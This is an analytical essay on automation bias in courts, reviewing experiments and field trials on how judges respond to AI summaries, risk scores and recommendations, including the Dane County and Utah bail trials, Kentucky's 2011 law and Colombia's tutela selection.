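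Ash's broader defence is that judges are already using AI, so courts should give them better tools and training and "encourage the judges not to rely on it too much". That is a good reason to prefer JudgeGPT to an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't show that judges who use JudgeGPT decide as independently as they would without it.

Pakistani trial judges also have little support staff, unlike judges in the American courts where clerks and staff attorneys read first. So if JudgeGPT gained influence over rulings, much of it was probably influence that judges, not junior readers, used to have. In November 2025, outside the trial, the researchers also gave accounts to 22 private secretaries at the Peshawar High Court. A ruling there could now reflect a secretary's question and JudgeGPT's answer, with the judge seeing only the result.

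The trial did not measure whether a judge would rule differently in the same case without the AI's view, or with a different view from the AI. The researchers could have tested this by putting mock case files in the course assignments, since more than 95 percent of the enrolled judges submitted at least one assignment.

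## Laboratory experiments on automation bias in legal decisions

Laboratory experiments can give people the same case with different advice and compare their decisions, which the Pakistani trial did not do. Researchers have run such experiments with judges, public officials and members of the public acting as judges. Few of them gave real judges advice from software, and the best-known ones did not test court clerks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on how decision aids affect legal decisions as "still in its infancy".

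### Numbers that judges should ignore

Irrelevant numbers sway judges even when no software is involved. In an early experiment, 167 US federal magistrate judges set damages for someone badly hurt by a delivery truck. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them refused the plainly hopeless request, but they then awarded less money than the other judges.

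*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes several experiments. In one, administrative law judges set damages for a worker whose supervisor had used racial slurs against her and then fired her. She mentioned a similar case on a television court show, and half of the judges also learned that the award on the show was $415,300. In another, 131 judges sentenced a man for a stabbing in a bar. Of these, 71 were asked for the sentence in years and the other 60 in months.

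| What differed for some of the judges | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| A hopeless request that mentioned $75,000 | $1,249,000 (average) | $882,000 (average) |
| The $415,300 award on a television show | $6,250 (median) | $50,000 (median) |
| A form that asked for months instead of years | 9.7 years (average) | 5.5 years (average) |

We can compare these effects by how far the judges moved towards the number they saw. The magistrate judges moved 31 percent of the way from $1,249,000 to $75,000. Judges who saw the television award moved only 11 percent of the way to $415,300, but this multiplied the typical award by eight.

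Judges might reasonably have treated some of these numbers as information. A defendant's request to dismiss, for example, could hint that the injury was not so serious. But German judges' sentences also followed a roll of two dice, which had no bearing on the case, though the dice may have made it hard for them to take the exercise seriously. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, have since tested 563 judges and found that a street address also influenced the numbers they gave.

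A court that introduces AI summaries should therefore consider which numbers they contain and where. In the $4,200 debt case, the evidence largely fixes the amount, so anchoring can do little harm. Judges have much more freedom when they set prison sentences or damages for pain. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers advise judges to avoid seeing irrelevant numbers or to rely on sensible guidelines. Adding a second number to offset the first doesn't help, because people tend to focus on one of the two. In an injury case, the court could leave the amount demanded out of the summary until the judge has written down a figure.

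### One risk assessment, two defendants

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) had 340 real judges each read one of four versions of a drug case and choose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included an assessment of his risk of reoffending, which was the same for both men.

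Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the chances that the judges would lock him up.

| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient to the poorer man without the assessment, but harsher to him with it. Skeem and colleagues think the assessment led judges to treat poverty as a reason to expect another crime rather than as a partial excuse for this one.

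The two columns average about 53 percent in both rows. A court that tracked only its overall imprisonment rate would have concluded that the assessment had no effect, even though it changed each defendant's chance of imprisonment by about 15 percentage points. A triage label could have a similarly hidden effect. If staff who see "possible defects" search harder through the papers of people without lawyers, the label could change which people lose while the total number stays the same.

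The exact figures are uncertain. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 85 judges, and each 15-point shift has a margin of error of about 15 points. The reversal between the two men is better supported. Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which either probation or prison was reasonable. They expect weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges see a fuller file and meet the defendant.

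This experiment measures influence but not over-reliance, because neither sentence was wrong. Much of law has this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Over-reliance is easier to study in checks for missed deadlines than in sentencing, because experts can usually agree on whether a deadline was missed.

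### Officials and advice that contradicts the evidence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more readily than the expert's. The result was the same in a second experiment with 904 people and in a third with 1,345 civil servants.

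Participants could have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally but too much, so these results don't mean that people resist bad advice. But the comparison with a human adviser is the relevant one for a court where clerks already write the memos. If judges behave like these participants, they will defer to a program's memo about as much as they deferred to a clerk's.

The second experiment also found that people follow advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again it made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare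 benefit cases, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert. That may be right, but civil servants could also differ from the public in other ways, and a single experiment at one moment isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) concludes that Dutch police officers trusted an AI recommendation when it confirmed their own professional judgment. This suggests that the tool had little influence on their decisions, but also that it was unlikely to correct their mistakes. A judge with a strong first impression of a case might likewise accept the parts of a summary that fit that impression.

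More recent evidence suggests that the source of advice can matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the objective mark if the score was labelled as AI's rather than a person's. For example, if experts left an error of 5 points in a score labelled as human, they would leave 6.1 points in one labelled as AI. The difference is modest, and marking student work is different from judging cases, but the study is a reason not to treat the Dutch results as settled.

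### Wrong advice about guilt

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested members of the public on criminal cases with a known right answer. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three cases, about a killing, threats and trespassing. For each case they read seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

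Half of the participants saw the AI's rating straight after the statements and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgment on the next screen. The others gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Both groups could choose high, medium or low. The results below are for the case in which the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
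| Correct in their own judgment, with no AI rating on screen | 66% (49 of 74) | 37% (28 of 76) |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% (32 of 74) | 34% (26 of 76) |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 14% (10 of 74) | 20% (15 of 76) |

Of the 150 people, 25 accepted the AI's wrong rating and only 58 gave the right answer at that step. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the one the witnesses supported. Many of them apparently chose it as a compromise between the two.

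In its statistics, a court would count these 67 people as having overridden the tool. The override rate in this case was 83 percent, yet most participants still gave the wrong answer. A real verdict has no middle option, but sentences and damages do, so a judge who rejects a bad recommendation may still choose a sentence or award partway towards it.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with only the clearest witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the nine. This time participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). When the evidence pointed to innocence, those who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong rating gave an average of 18.1, and those who had seen it gave 28.2. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. If we treat a "high" rating from the AI as 100 and a "low" one as 0, seeing the wrong rating moved the average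 11 to 12 percent of the way towards it, about as far as the television award moved judges.

Correct advice clearly helped in only one of the two experiments. In the first, 63 percent of participants who saw the AI's advice before judging were right in both cases where the advice was correct, compared with 35 percent of those who judged first. The second experiment found no clear difference. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct support is less useful than it seems, while incorrect support does real harm. However, they had made the evidence in the second experiment so clear that participants had little need for correct advice.

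They also contrast their participants with officials in Catalonia, who depart from the ratings of RisCanvi, a prison risk tool, only 3.2 percent of the time. But the Catalan figure covers all ratings, while the laboratory figure covers only ratings that were wrong.

### Following a score

Other researchers have tested how members of the public use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In a study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants made a prediction, saw a program's prediction and could then revise their own. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their answer in 7 percent of cases. But if the program already agreed with them in 65 cases out of 100, seven changes would mean that they gave way in one disagreement out of five. Participants also knew that the program was right only 68 percent of the time, while court staff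 may not know how accurate their program is.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people with an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but still worse than the algorithm alone. According to Agudo and colleagues, the participants followed the advice more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. As with the sentencing judges and the Dutch teachers, people's beliefs about a group affected how they used the advice, which a test of the software alone would not show.

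Screening job applicants is closer to triage than predicting crime is. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Without a biased AI, they chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they did too, up to 90 percent of the time. The applicants had similar qualifications, so participants lost little by following the AI, and they might have resisted it more if it had recommended someone plainly worse. But court staff also face many similar files, and a triage label could easily determine which ones they examine more closely.

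These experiments do not prove that judges would react the same way. Agudo and colleagues defend testing members of the public by citing a later study by Green and Chen, which found that professionals and lay people behaved alike. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, instead found that people with more professional experience relied less on AI. It adds that they may therefore also ignore good advice. Experienced judges could be misled less by a tool's errors than the volunteers in these studies, but also benefit less from its correct advice.

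### Deciding before seeing the AI

A court could ask staff to record their own view before the tool shows its answer. In another experiment by Green and Chen, people were most accurate when they estimated a defendant's risk, saw the algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. They did worse when they saw the algorithm first or not at all. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion made better choices and followed it less, though it still influenced them.

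The results of Agudo and colleagues are less encouraging. People who judged first gave much better initial answers, but they lost most of that advantage after seeing the AI's wrong answer. In the first experiment, the remaining lead of 43 to 34 percent could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a benefit of 20 points or more. In the second, 31 percent of those who judged first and 30 percent of the others correctly judged all three cases in which the AI was wrong, which makes a large benefit unlikely. No group answered twice without AI, so some of the decline could be people changing their minds on their own.

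Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Green and Chen averaged results across good and bad advice, while Agudo and colleagues looked at bad advice separately. Someone who has already formed a view may use good advice better but still be swayed by bad advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because Buçinca's participants also did better when the advice was bad. For now, it seems sensible to record the first answer so that a supervisor can compare it with the final one, but not to assume that writing it down protects the decision.

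Agudo and colleagues propose having a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person resolve any disagreement. This could catch errors, but it gives up the time that courts hoped to save. Suppose staff spend four minutes on each of 1,000 files, and the AI disagrees with them on 150. The first reading takes 67 hours and reviewing the disagreements at the same pace takes another ten, so the court spends 15 percent more time than it did without AI. The extra time could be worth it for evictions or prison terms, but a court that bought the tool to clear a backlog is unlikely to use it this way.

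### Hurry, explanations and citations

Courts tend to use AI when they are short of time, and time pressure appears to make people rely on it more. In the pathology experiment, the AI's suggestion influenced final judgments more when participants had to hurry. This is probably because hurried people have less chance to gather evidence against the suggestion, which is also true in legal decisions, although the experiment did not test those.

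The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Rachlinski and colleagues point out that having to give reasons usually weakens anchoring. Judges often have to give reasons, but people can write a sensible explanation for a number they reached for a bad reason. When the researchers asked judges in the television experiment to explain their awards, the $415,300 figure had just as much influence.

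The evidence is weak that AI systems are safer when they explain their advice, as many designers hope. The Dutch police officers did not trust recommendations more when they came with explanations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, cited by Worledge and colleagues, tested explanations on tasks that included questions from the US law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

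*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues convincingly that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person check the answer, and that most explanations don't. In the debt case, a tool might wrongly write, "The claim is in time because the last payment falls within the four-year period." This sounds like a reason, but a reader can't check it without finding the payment. If the tool instead wrote "Last payment 3 March 2019 (statement, page 14)", the reader could check it in a few seconds.

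This fits the Default Assistant trial, in which students who had page citations caught most of the tool's errors, though some still followed wrong recommendations. The trial did not compare citations with free explanations, so the case for citations rests partly on argument. A citation to page 14 also cannot reveal a later payment on page 31 that the tool missed.

### When there is no recommendation to reject

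Nearly all of these experiments with software gave people a score, a rating or a recommended choice. An AI summary may contain none of these, so the results may not apply to summaries.

A summary should be less dangerous in one respect, because "the defendant has not responded" pushes a judge towards a decision less directly than "high probability of guilt" does. A judge who distrusts AI might also find a summary easier to treat as background.

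But the anchoring experiments suggest that judges can be influenced without a recommendation. In the bar stabbing case, the average sentence was more than four years shorter when judges saw the word "months" instead of "years", though nobody had advised them to be lenient. A standard heading in a summary could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

The participants in the guilt experiments read all the witness statements before they saw the AI's rating, so they had grounds to doubt it, and most departed from it. A judge who sees only a summary may have no such grounds, so laboratory results on wrong ratings may underestimate the harm from a bad summary.

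Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People may act on a system's wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence for both, but the evidence on overlooked problems comes from settings such as aviation and the monitoring of automated tasks. The legal experiments tested wrong advice. A summary that leaves out the date of the last payment risks the second kind of error, for which the closest evidence comes from pilots and operators rather than judges.

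The usual safeguards are also harder to apply to a summary. A confirm-or-change button gives the judge nothing to change, and to decide before seeing the summary, the judge would have to read the file it was meant to replace. Judges could list the facts they need before opening the summary, so that they can see if one is missing, though busy judges may not keep this up.

An experiment that leaves the payment date out of half the summaries could also test whether their stated source matters. Suppose 200 judges receive the same late debt claim, with a summary and the full file one click away. Labels would attribute half the summaries with the date, and half of those without it, to a clerk and the rest to AI.

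| Judges who wrongly grant the claim | Clerk's summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Date included | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Date omitted | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

In these invented results, the omission changes the outcome for 25 of the 50 judges who believe a clerk wrote the summary and 33 of the 50 who believe AI wrote it. The omission matters far more than the label, and the difference of eight judges between the two labels could be due to chance. Researchers could also record which judges opened the file, to see whether they check an AI summary less often than a clerk's. Recruiting 200 judges is difficult but possible, since Skeem and colleagues recruited 340 and Rachlinski and Wistrich recruited 563.

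## Court records: what judges do with risk scores

American courts have used risk scores in criminal cases for decades, so their records show how judges treat software's advice when a real person may go to jail, which laboratory experiments can't show. A pretrial risk score predicts whether a defendant will commit a new crime or miss a court date if released before trial. A sentencing score predicts whether someone will reoffend after conviction. Judges have often departed from these scores, though critics feared they would rubber-stamp them. In one state, however, a recommendation changed many decisions without giving judges any new information.

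### From a checklist to a recommendation

Most of these tools are simple checklists. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 12-question checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. A defendant got 7 points for being charged while another case was pending, 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse and 2 for having no settled local address. Someone with all four scored 13, the top of the moderate range, and one more point for having no verified means of support made them high risk. Judges learned only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

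The best-studied tool is the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of new crime and one for the risk of missing court, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A grid converts these into a recommendation, such as release without payment. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations in the grid together. A person with the same scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

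### Two randomised trials

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing soon after arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. In even-numbered cases only, staff also supplied a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

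Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the risk score's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5 percent when the judge had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give the first figure, rounded to 70 percent, as the rate at which judges who had the score followed it.

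Assuming the recommendation never caused the judge to decide against it, the judge switched to follow it in about 19 percent of the cases where the two would otherwise have differed. The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 6 to 32 percent. Some of these cases were probably close calls. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing for a man who was accused of punching a woman and had missed a court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favoured release.

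The same research team has since run a larger trial in four Utah counties, reporting on 9,855 first arrests in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers, which is closer to how courts handle default judgments and many appeals.

The trials' published figures give the following percentages.

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
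|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail although the tool favoured release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Release although the tool did not favour it | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, while the Dane County judge was more lenient. In both places, the recommendation moved decisions towards the tool by about six percentage points overall. By the same calculation as before, Utah judges switched to the tool's recommendation in only about one in ten of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. They decided against the recommendation in more than half of the cases in which they saw it.

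In Dane County, the judge set cash bail in 25.2 percent of cases without the score and 25.6 percent with it. The rates were close because the score led to more cash bail for some defendants and less for others. The overall rate therefore hid the score's effect, as it did in the sentencing experiment with the two defendants.

### Did the decisions get better?

Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision. If someone on cash bail stays out of trouble, the bail may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

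Randomisation avoids part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so about the same number in each would behave well on a signature bond, though nobody knows that number. If 600 defendants in the first group get signature bonds and behave well, and 620 in the second group do, then about 20 fewer people in the second group got cash bail unnecessarily. Researchers can calculate that difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary bail orders.

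Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate or clearly help the judge choose which recommendations to reject. They also estimated that using the tool alone would have led to cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent under the judge, and that more of those orders would have been unnecessary. An early open language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the scoring tool. Current models might do better, but a fair comparison with the judge would require giving them the police account and the lawyers' arguments too.

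Some of the tool's harshness came from the grid that local officials chose, rather than from prediction errors. A more lenient grid would have produced fewer unnecessary bail orders from the same scores.

In January 2024, Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, again finding modest changes in decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58 percent without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Among all defendants, 28 percent of the group with scores committed a new offence, compared with 27 percent of the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

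Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail also seems to have made little difference, since only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail.

The second reason alone could explain why crime did not change. If the tool changes six decisions in 100, and bail can affect the behaviour of one defendant in 20, only about three defendants in 1,000 will behave differently. A trial of this size could not detect that. The flat crime rate therefore doesn't show that the commissioners ignored the tool. A defendant who had to find $500 because of a score was affected by it whether or not crime changed.

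Imai and colleagues show that whether the score improved decisions in Utah depends on how heavily one weighs the harms of cash bail, new crime and needless detention. If cash bail is considered very harmful, decisions made with the score are better, mainly because it made judges more lenient. With less weight on bail, the comparison is often inconclusive or favours decisions made without the score.

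Before the final results of its randomized trial were in, Dane County announced that every eligible defendant in custody would get a printed score from January 2020 (county memo, Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The Dane County Community Justice Council's *Pretrial Subcommittee Initiatives* still links the tool, combined with other improvements, to more releases and less use of bail. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* provides some evidence for this from Mecklenburg County, which released more defendants after a wider reform, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But that study compared the county with what earlier trends would have predicted, and can't easily separate the effect of the score from that of the other changes.

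### When a recommendation gives a judge cover

A recommendation may affect a judge's decision even if the judge learns nothing from it. When a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the mistake is public, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame if the person released commits a serious crime.

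Kentucky provides a good test because its judges had risk levels before they had recommendations. In early 2011, 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges released only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail. In June, a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent in the low- and moderate-risk cases, and by around 40 percent for defendants just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

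The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. To allow for this, Albright estimated that judges had used the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After this correction, the recommendation alone accounted for a rise of 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, but decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

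Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of reoffending. Rating how bad each outcome would be, the judge gives 10 to being personally blamed for a new offense and 1.5 to detaining the defendant needlessly. The expected blame is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation halves the blame, the expected blame falls to 1 and the judge releases the same defendant, even though the predicted risk is still 20 percent.

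Albright did not observe why judges followed the recommendation. They might have done so out of respect for the legislature, for example. But other evidence also suggests that public blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe a similar mechanism in theory, in which a recommendation becomes a default and rejecting it has a downside for the decision-maker.

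This effect may be stronger for a label than for a summary. A judge who grants a debt claim marked "no defects found" can point to the label if the claim turns out to have been filed too late. A neutral summary gives the judge less protection from blame because it contains no recommendation to grant the claim.

### Little change in who went to jail

The Kentucky result seems to conflict with earlier research by the economist Megan Stevenson, who first studied the 2011 law. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. Albright's results imply a similar rise of about 14 points (a 50 percent increase from 32 percent, in 90 percent of cases). But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration.

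Both findings can be true because some of the defendants whom judges now released without bail would previously have paid it and gone home anyway. The brief also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools, so a statewide average could hide large changes in some courtrooms. The Kentucky tool also increased racial disparities in pretrial release, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

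From 2003, Virginia used a risk tool at sentencing to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often rejected the tool's recommendations, and that its influence fell over time. When judges departed from the tool, they tended to give shorter sentences on the basis of age, marital status and employment, and longer ones when the defendant was Black. A simulation suggested that following every recommendation would have sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending.

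The decline over time is evidence against the idea that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves once a tool becomes routine, but it doesn't rule this out for other tools. Virginia's judges could weigh age or family circumstances for reasons unrelated to risk, such as mercy, and may have gone back to doing so. A clerk checking for a missing signature has no comparable reason to reject a correct answer.

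### Are judges right to override?

Frequent overrides keep judges in control, but they help defendants and the public only if the judges are right often enough. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied whether judges override well in a US city where the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. That makes an override easier to assess than a sentencing decision, in which judges also weigh punishment and mercy.

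One study found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The sample was small (62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi), but the finding seriously challenges the assumption that a human reviewer improves the result.

The remaining judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used better information from the case reports. They were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though the address predicted little.

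This seems at odds with Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge. But the places, tools and judges were different, and, as Raji and Liu point out, the Dane County data came from a single judge. The safest conclusion is that a court can't assume either its judges or its software will do better. It has to check the overrides, and a policy that discouraged all of them would also discourage the correct ones.

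Simulations have suggested that algorithms could achieve much more. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent. Those reductions would require everyone to follow the algorithm, but many judges reject it when they receive it only as advice.

### How far the records answer the fear of rubber-stamping

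Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The first two conclusions are well supported for the tools studied. The strongest evidence comes from the randomised trials, where judges kept to their own view in most cases where they disagreed with the tool.

The review also cites a combined analysis of 22 observational studies that found a more than "modest" fall in incarceration. The odds of incarceration fell by 37 percent. At that rate, a court that had jailed half its defendants would jail about 39 percent. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so it makes sense to give the trials more weight.

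The conclusion about over-reliance is less secure, because a high override rate can't establish it, for the reasons given earlier. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The mistaken recommendations still affected the sentences, whether they were too high or too low. Judges therefore don't reliably catch errors in advice, even when it comes from a worksheet and not a computer.

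The tools in these studies were also crude. Judges might defer more often, and with better reason, to software that processed the whole case file and was usually right. The Dane County judge saw the score in only half the cases, which may have made old habits less likely to change.

### A score competes with the file, a summary replaces it

The more important limit is that a judge who gets a risk score still sees the rest of the case. In Dane County, the commissioner had the police account and could listen to lawyers on both sides, so a commissioner who thought the score was wrong had other information to weigh against it. If a judge reads an AI summary instead of the file, most of the facts the judge would need to disagree with the summary come from the summary itself.

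In the debt case, suppose a tool rates the $4,200 claim as having a 5 percent chance of a serious defect, and the judge also reads the file. The judge can see from the payment date that the claim is late and ignore the rating. If the judge instead reads only a summary that omits the date, even an independent judge would grant the claim, because there is no rating to distrust and no sign that the claim is late.

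The Utah trial comes close to this contrast. The judges rejected the score's recommendation in about half the cases, but their main account of each arrest was a paragraph or two that almost always came from the arresting officer. That affidavit is in effect a first reader's summary, and the officer has an interest in the result. The judges could search the defendant's criminal history online, but no defence lawyer was there to say what the officer had left out. They could therefore reject the score's recommendation and still depend heavily on the officer's text. The trial randomised only the score, so it can't show how many decisions a different affidavit would have changed.

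Older research also suggests that judges resist some kinds of advice less than others. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge may therefore be wary of a computer's score but still rely on a familiar source, and could treat an AI summary the same way if it looks like an ordinary clerk's memo.

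Summaries could also make overrides worse. The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done so by noticing aggravating circumstances in the case reports. If a summary leaves those out and judges don't open the file, even the best judges lose the information that made their overrides useful. A summary that includes them prominently might instead help weaker judges, who had been looking at less relevant details such as an out-of-state address.

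The argument for greater dependence on summaries is logically strong, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies varied a summary. A court could test it on a random sample of files. One judge would decide from the AI summary and another from the full file, and a third would resolve any disagreement before the ruling took effect. Judges also disagree when they read the same material, so the court would need a second sample in which both judges read the full file. If pairs disagreed in 15 cases out of 100 with the full file and in 25 when one judge had only the summary, the summary would account for about ten of the 25 disagreements. The third judge's reading could then show whether those ten arose because the summary left out facts or because of how it presented them.

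## Triage and summary tools in working courts

Colombia's Constitutional Court has long relied on short summaries to choose its cases, because its justices have no time to open most of the files. Law students and recent graduates usually write these summaries. In 2018 the court began testing software for the same first reading, which led to PretorIA, a program that labels judgments by topic. Courts in Brazil, Germany, England and California have adopted or tested other triage and summary tools. The Colombian example is especially useful for studying who decides, because researchers had described the students' work before the software arrived.

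### Two justices and 43,000 files

A tutela is a request for a judge to protect a fundamental right quickly. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) explains that anyone can file one with almost any judge, who has ten days to rule. A typical claimant might be a woman whose insurer refuses to pay for a cancer drug. Once any appeal is over, the judge must send the file to the Constitutional Court, which can choose whether to review the ruling.

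Each month the Corte Constitucional draws lots to pick two of its nine justices, who choose the rulings to review. Under the court's rules of procedure, *Acuerdo 01CC 25* (2025), the two don't have to give reasons for individual files, and nobody can appeal their choice. If they disagree about a file, the court doesn't take it.

The court's president, Paola Meneses, put the number of incoming tutelas at 5,600 a day in August 2026, according to Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026). She expected the court to need until 2028 to catch up. In 2019 the court received about 2,400 a day. It received 620,242 files that year and issued 404 tutela rulings, or about 1,500 files per ruling, though one ruling can cover several files.

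In one selection round, the court considered 42,957 files, according to a notice from the Corte Constitucional (2022). At one minute per file, a justice would need 716 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. The two justices had formal authority over every file, but they can't have read more than a small fraction of them.

A file can reach the justices in three ways. Someone in a justice's office can preselect it based on a summary, or a citizen can ask the court to consider it. If the justices have already declined to select it, another justice or one of three public bodies, such as the Ombudsman, can ask them to reconsider, a request that Colombian law calls an insistence. A file that nobody selects goes back to the court it came from.

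### The students who read first

*El problema del procesamiento de información en la selección de tutelas* (Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo, 2010) describes how this first reading was done before AI, using court documents and interviews with a dozen officials. The court had 33 judicial assistants for the work, generally law students or recent graduates, and none of them did it full time. From 1992 to 2010, the court had to study between 190 and 1,000 files a day.

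At 1,000 files a day, each of the 33 assistants had about 30. At today's 5,600, the same 33 people would each have about 170, or less than three minutes per file in an eight-hour day. The court may well have more readers now, but it would need about 185 to get back to 30 files each.

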